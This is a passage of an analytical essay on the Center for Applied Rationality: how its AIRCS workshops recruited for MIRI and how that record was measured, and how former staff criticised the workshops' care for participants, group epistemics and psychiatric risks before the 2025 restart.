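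This is decent evidence that CFAR mattered to some people, but little evidence of how much AIRCS mattered. Respondents wrote in AIRCS or the summer programme by name, but the analysts split the credit for the joint programmes equally between CFAR and MIRI, at Salamon's suggestion, so AIRCS has no score of its own. Most of the influences they recorded also dated from 2015 to 2018, and AIRCS began only in February 2018.

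The sample is also a problem because, as Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways*, it consists mainly of success stories. Open Philanthropy invited people whose careers it already thought promising, so it probably would not have invited anyone whom a workshop had put off the field entirely. The survey was not fully independent either, since Open Philanthropy funded both CFAR and MIRI, and leaders of both were among those who advised it on the survey's design.

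Newer programmes haven't solved this problem either. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has run a proper study of their counterfactual effect. It found only recruitment posts as the source for one programme's claim that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and only an appeal for donations as the source for another's figure of 70%. CFAR's reporting was rather good by comparison, because it volunteered that three of its 12 had left.

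#### The missing stories

Public accounts from AIRCS graduates would help, but they are hard to find. CFAR did not name its 12. In December 2019 MIRI introduced four new recruits to its donors (Evan Hubinger, Jeremy Schlatter, Seraphina Nix and Rafe Kennedy) without saying which of them, if any, had come through AIRCS. Hubinger had already interned at OpenAI and co-written a well-known alignment paper, so even if he attended a workshop, that would not show that AIRCS brought him into alignment research.

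The testimonies CFAR did publish concern its older workshops. Patrick LaVictoire, for example, told CFAR that a 2012 workshop had helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley. It had also deepened his ties to people around MIRI, which led him to MIRI's own workshops, then a joint paper, and then a job there in 2015. If AIRCS worked this slowly for some people, a count taken at the end of 2019 would have missed them.

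CFAR also believed it did a lot of good without changing anyone's job, for instance by helping people reason about existential risk and introducing them to each other. The review's author guessed that such effects made up about half of CFAR's total impact, but conceded that the evidence for them was less clear. Nobody has measured these effects, though they may well be real.

### What were the hires for?

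CFAR told its donors that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who thought little of that research should value CFAR's impact less.

An outside reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors at the end of 2019 called workshops like AIRCS "very valuable" as a way into the field for technically talented people, and considered the supply of such people one of the field's main bottlenecks. The reviewer pointed to hires at MIRI and elsewhere but had no first-hand experience of the workshops, and so was endorsing the idea and the same hiring record that CFAR was citing.

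MIRI was hiring for the mostly private research it had started in 2017. In 2024, MIRI described this work as "engineering-heavy", which explains why it wanted so many programmers. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was most excited by one part of it, an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align. This attempt was meant to avoid relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by adjusting them in many small steps to reduce their errors.

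In December 2019 Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and he thought MIRI would get results it found more exciting before too long. MIRI planned to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. The charity reviewer gave little weight to the admission of slow progress, reasoning that such reports mostly reflect how strongly each organisation promotes itself.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported more mildly that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back. Some of the staff on the project tried to rescue it, others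 moved to new experiments, and some left MIRI because it was turning away from the kind of work that had particularly suited them.

This lowers the value of what AIRCS achieved, at least for the six people who went to MIRI. It doesn't show that recruiting them was a mistake, since ambitious research often fails and MIRI could not have known the result beforehand. People who left could also take their skills to other alignment groups, though MIRI did not say how many did or how many of those who left had come through AIRCS. But a count of hires doesn't distinguish researchers on failed projects from those on successful ones. Anyone who followed CFAR's advice to judge its impact by MIRI's work would have had to lower their estimate sharply within a year.

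### How the series ended

In March 2020 the pandemic ended gatherings of strangers in a shared house. MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. They liked the quiet, and MIRI began to consider leaving Berkeley permanently.

The pandemic stopped the workshops, but it doesn't explain why they didn't resume. MIRI did not lack money, and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above the top of the range it had planned. But it no longer had the research programme for which it had been recruiting. Salamon was open to running something similar if other groups would help with the expenses or lend researchers, and expected it to be less tied to MIRI. As of 2023, MIRI was not actively planning any more AIRCS workshops.

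## What have former staff, and Tyre himself, said against CFAR?

CFAR ran very little for the public in the five years after the pandemic began. In 2025 it announced two pilot workshops modeled on its old mainline ones, and the comments under the announcement turned into a long argument about how CFAR had treated people. Some critics said staff had treated individual participants badly, which Anna Salamon denies. Others thought the workshops had made groups worse at thinking, and she largely accepts that.

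### Whose interests came first?

Duncan Sabien, who had directed CFAR's curriculum and written its handbook, said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going to its new workshops. He had not been in contact with CFAR since leaving in 2019 and did not confidently predict what the workshops would be like. But he had worked with many of the people who would run them, and he did not trust some of those people with anyone in a vulnerable state. He had told at least one of them so by email in June 2022 and got no reply.

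Sabien thinks a workshop makes people vulnerable because they spend days at an isolated retreat questioning their goals and habits, among instructors of higher status. He had assumed that all his colleagues felt roughly the same duty to participants that doctors have to patients, but he came to believe that some did not. He said he had directly observed that certain staff had their own agendas, often undisclosed, and that a participant's interests could come second, third or lower. Looking back, he thought that the people running the old workshops were, in one crucial way, not even trying to be responsible and careful.

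He also thought that none of this was a problem for over 95% of participants. That limits the charge, but Salamon counted about 1,800 people at the longer events, so it could still have been a problem for as many as 90. If the harm is that rare, praise from satisfied participants is weak evidence against it, because nearly all participants would be satisfied either way. Sabien made a similar point after 18 people had voted on his warning and the score stood at −2, which he took to mean that close to half of them agreed. But the same reasoning discounts almost any evidence in CFAR's favour, so his claim needs specifics, and he gave none.

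Salamon replied that she "did and do feel a duty of care". She said that when she had a purpose that bore on her dealings with a participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she had generally told that person. A reader objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't, and she granted that this might be true. Sabien answered that he hadn't meant only the agendas about AI. Salamon maintained that there had never been problems of the kind he described, and that she and other staff had always kept to basic ethical standards with participants.

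Tyre mostly sided with Salamon. He wrote that her description broadly matched his experience of working with her, and he defended the staff's conduct even at AIRCS, where they were judging the people they were trying to help. He also urged Sabien to be more specific, though he accepted that Sabien might not be free to share everything. He argued that if readers knew the details, some might decide the behaviour was harmless, and CFAR could respond to particular points. Without details, he thought, "an unanswerable miasma" would surround CFAR that people could gossip about for years. Sabien said he was already being as specific as he could and wished he could say more.

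Tyre said he could speak only about what he had seen, and he was one of the staff. Salamon's later admissions are more useful. In a fundraising post at the end of 2025, CFAR published her list of things about the old workshops that she could no longer tolerate. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time. She had judged which participants deserved attention mostly by whether they might do good safety work, give money or organise other alumni, and had been too tired to care much about what else they had to offer. In the earlier discussion, she had said that she harmed people by trying to reason with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Most of the people she harmed were not mainline participants, and some felt that their lives wouldn't matter if they stopped working at CFAR or MIRI.

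Salamon concedes that other aims affected how much attention a participant got, which is a good part of what Sabien alleged, but she doesn't admit to deceiving anyone. They still disagree about whether staff hid those aims or used people against their own interests, and nobody has published evidence that would settle it. Two other former instructors, Renshin (also known as Lauren Lee) and Adam Scholl, publicly welcomed the restart. Several of Salamon's old friends and colleagues told her more quietly that they weren't sure it was a good idea.

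### Narrative syncing

Salamon does regret CFAR's effect on how people in groups form their beliefs. *Narrative Syncing* proposes that term for statements meant mainly to bring people into line on how "we" think or talk about something. "Colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays" is an example if the speaker is setting up the colloquium, because saying it helps make it true, while "It will probably rain tomorrow" is not, because saying it doesn't affect the weather. Salamon thinks that groups need some narrative syncing, but that it does damage when people mistake it for information about the world.

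Her main example comes from AIRCS. Alec, a composite of several participants, asks which career he should choose to help with AI risk. Salamon says truthfully that she isn't sure, names a few groups that are hiring, and suggests he work out his own view of the problem. Alec is frustrated and wonders why he signed up. In another version, she tells him to study machine learning and apply to safety organisations. He is content, but she feels "vaguely dirty/contaminated".

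She later decided that Alec had been asking which careers would make the group regard him as a committed member. She had answered honestly, but had not said that she was refusing to tell him this. That was all the more confusing because elsewhere in the workshop she did help decide who and what belonged. If she could do it over, she would tell Alec that the group tries not to have an approved answer, and offer to help him find funding for whatever direction he chose. She points out that this would still be narrative syncing, but she wouldn't be presenting it as a fact about AI.

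The disguised version can mislead Alec into treating a membership rule as expert advice. It can also silence others, because doubting the advice now looks like challenging the group.

By 2020 Salamon had come to think there was too much of this in her work at CFAR and in her recruiting for MIRI. *Comment reply*, which tries to explain why CFAR didn't get further with its art of rationality, describes its effect on AIRCS. MIRI kept its research private, so participants could not judge the work, and she wanted them to see how well the staff could think. She told herself she was giving them real evidence. In practice she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often kept quiet when she disagreed with MIRI, and chose classes partly to make the staff look competent. She suspects this got in the way of real conversation.

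Her account of Internal Double Crux, a technique for resolving internal conflicts, is more worrying. She based it partly on the way mathematicians read a textbook, arguing with themselves until a proven theorem also seems obvious. Many people went through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She featured it prominently at AIRCS and MSFP, in significant part because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burnt out badly on AI safety work. After a session with her, he was no longer very worried about burnout, so he went back, and a year or so later he burnt out again. She has several similar stories. She guesses that people often used the technique to talk themselves into things they already had some motive to believe.

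Salamon says she did try to improve people's thinking without steering them to her opinions. But the donor who warned in 2016 that CFAR's worry about AI would shape its teaching seems to have been right, at least about this technique. Salamon labels her explanation "personal guesswork" and speaks only for herself. Still, she developed the technique and chose to promote it, so her doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's.

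Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had found CFAR's events very helpful, thought that they had also "not infrequently" damaged people's judgment for group-related reasons. He thought CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not let newcomers be authors of the group's story nearly as much as they should have. He compared the problem to a hydra because repeated fixes had not reached the underlying problem. He conceded that such a problem is hard to describe accurately and to judge. Salamon agreed that patching doesn't work well, and said this was more or less why the restart had taken five years. She thought Benson-Tilsen was still mostly pessimistic about her new plans.

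### Jessica Taylor's account

An earlier dispute had raised some of the same questions. In 2021, after a former member of another organisation, Leverage Research, described suffering there, Jessica Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

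Much of Taylor's post is about MIRI, where colleagues discouraged her from writing publicly about when advanced AI might arrive. But she also says that executives discouraged disclosures that would harm CFAR's image, and she recalls a remark of Salamon's that fits the worry about group judgment. Michael Vassar, who was collaborating with Taylor, had been criticising leaders at MIRI and CFAR, and Salamon complained that he was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took Salamon to mean that the community needed to agree on its leader. Years later, Salamon said she had been concerned about bias, because Vassar was prompting only downvotes.

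Taylor had a psychotic break involving psychedelics in October 2017 and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She knew of at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events, became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. Taylor acknowledged that these cases are hard to attribute to either organisation, because some of the people worked for neither. CFAR in particular had no clear boundary, only a series of events with different guests.

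Salamon at first replied that the post "speaks for me". Two of her colleagues objected strongly. One estimated that superiors at Leverage had spent at least ten times as many hours as those at CFAR "debugging" their subordinates, or working on their psychological problems. The other said that CFAR had never made staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and that it trained workshop mentors extensively to avoid psychological harm, though harm did sometimes happen. Salamon conceded that her comment was giving many people a false impression. The comparison with Leverage therefore looks exaggerated, at least for CFAR. But the colleague defending CFAR also mentioned about three staff members whose jobs had involved debugging in ways Salamon now felt uncomfortable with.

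### How dangerous were the workshops?

The 2025 announcement advised people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis that they probably should not come, or should at least ask a psychiatrist first. Adele, a LessWrong user, found it strange that the community was not more alarmed, because a person with psychosis can no longer tell what is real, and rationality training is largely supposed to improve that ability.

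Salamon responded that, among the 1,800 or so people who had attended events of at least four and a half days, she knew of two who had full-blown manic or psychotic episodes at a workshop or shortly afterwards. One was in CFAR's early years. That participant had had a milder episode a couple of years before, after reading the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. The other episode was in about 2018 and seemed to start when the participant tried cannabis, which another participant had supplied without the staff's knowledge. For comparison, Salamon knew of one episode among people who had been accepted and had committed to coming but had not yet attended.

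Two cases in 1,800 is one in 900, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be from about one in 250 to one in 7,400. The comparison group doesn't help much. Nearly everyone who attended had first waited to attend, so the two groups should be similar in size, but Salamon didn't say how long people waited or how long after a workshop she went on counting. Even if the two periods were equally long and equally risky, at least two of the three episodes would fall in the workshop group half the time by chance. CFAR was also more likely to hear about an episode at its own venue than about one in an applicant's home.

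Salamon said that she was sharing data, not arguing that the workshops were safe or unsafe. Her figures suggest that immediate breakdowns were rare, but they reveal little about whether a workshop contributed to a breakdown months later. They could also easily leave out Taylor's cases, which come from a whole social circle. People who run meditation retreats and other psychological workshops told Salamon that their events can occasionally trigger episodes too. After thinking it over, she agreed with Adele that a real rationality curriculum would make people less vulnerable to psychosis.

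### Tyre's criticism

Tyre thought Adele's complaint was important and pointed in the right direction, though he didn't accept it exactly as worded. He compared CFAR's techniques to Linux, an operating system that lets some people do much more with their computers but can stop basic things from working for everyone else. Powerful tools for changing how people think might likewise make some people worse at the basics. If so, he wrote, reducing that danger should be a huge priority.

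He then criticized "the rationality project", by which he meant more than CFAR, for often trying to do radically ambitious things without first mastering the "boring and bog standard basics". As a result, it often fell short of ordinary standards as well as its own ambitions. "We aimed to be faster than science," he wrote, but they often failed to meet the standards of a reasonably healthy scientific subfield. If he puts substantial effort into developing rationality again, he intends to do the basics really well first.

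He gave no examples, but Double Crux, his own speciality, is one. CFAR taught it for years, but the evidence that it works is still mostly impressions. Salamon describes the same weakness across the curriculum. She says CFAR kept classes if the staff found them convincing and participants liked them and seemed to change, and gave too little weight to whether the classes helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world.

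In a list of unsolved problems, CFAR added that its old techniques seemed to help with insights and five-minute tasks. But some staff thought the techniques made it harder, or at least no easier, to exercise, learn slowly from a textbook or be happy in a steady job. Two readers replied that they had kept up or increased their exercise after CFAR, so the evidence on this is also only anecdotal.

Tyre made a related argument in a short post, where he suggested that working on AI risk and other very large problems can be a way of hiding. The work feels important and friends admire it, but nobody can easily tell if it is failing. Someone who tries to build a successful dating app, or to get 10% more housing built in their city, will find out if they fail. He described this as mostly advice to himself. One reader objected that people who choose work because it is measurable may end up doing trivial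 things while a disaster approaches. That is a reasonable point about which problems to choose, but it doesn't excuse CFAR, which could have tested whether its classes improved people's reasoning without first solving anything about AI.

### Burnout and past mistakes

One former employee replaced someone who had burned out, then left "fairly burnt" in 2018. This employee doubted that more operations staff would have solved CFAR's burnout problem. In its 2019 review, CFAR said it was considering three-month sprints with a month's sabbatical between them. Salamon later compared the staff to a travelling band, often exhausted but obliged to perform. Many worked more than 60 hours a week. Salamon also thinks it was "iffy at best" to use CFAR's techniques to help a colleague push harder on a project one cared about.

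The same review reported that CFAR had reformed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies after investigating its mistakes in dealing with one man in its community. The review did not describe the new policies. When CFAR later advertised free workshops in Prague, a reader questioned whether it had put in place the safeguards it had said it needed.

### What changed in the restart

In June 2025 CFAR tried out a three-day mini-workshop at a summer camp. Pilot workshops of the old length followed in California that November and near Austin in January 2026, with about 25 participants and roughly eight hours of class a day. About two thirds of the material was classic CFAR. The new third encouraged people to work with their existing habits and motives instead of imposing techniques on them.

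CFAR made larger changes to what it wanted from people. It no longer aimed to recruit for AI safety, even though most of its donations before 2020 had come from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in other ways. All instructors now worked very part-time, partly for their health and partly so they could consider closing CFAR without losing their livelihoods. Salamon wanted participants to trust their own judgment about what to try, because she feared that people who practised deferring to CFAR might later defer to a cult. CFAR also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to show it did not claim to be the only one, but softened the request when readers found this awkward.

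After the November workshop, Salamon thought the problem of doing things "to" participants looked solved. She felt relaxed around them, and another instructor said that for the first time he liked the participants instead of feeling at war with them. This is encouraging but very early evidence. If 5% of participants were still badly served, more than a quarter of 25-person workshops would include none of them. CFAR also said it still could not check for unwanted psychological changes that might accompany the good ones.

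The fundraising post told donors that Sabien opposed the restart. It also disclosed that CFAR might bring back its co-founder Michael "Valentine" Smith, seven years after saying publicly that he would have no further staff or volunteer role. The November workshop had lost about $28,400, and CFAR had enough money for roughly four months. Salamon said that if the new approach could not pay for itself, she would close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

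CFAR was still running workshops a year later. On 3 December 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene (2026) announced the next one in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, for 23 to 27 March in the San Francisco Bay Area. They hoped it would feel like a small convention for rationality hobbyists, with most classes in the first half and the second half for fitting the new skills into everyday life.
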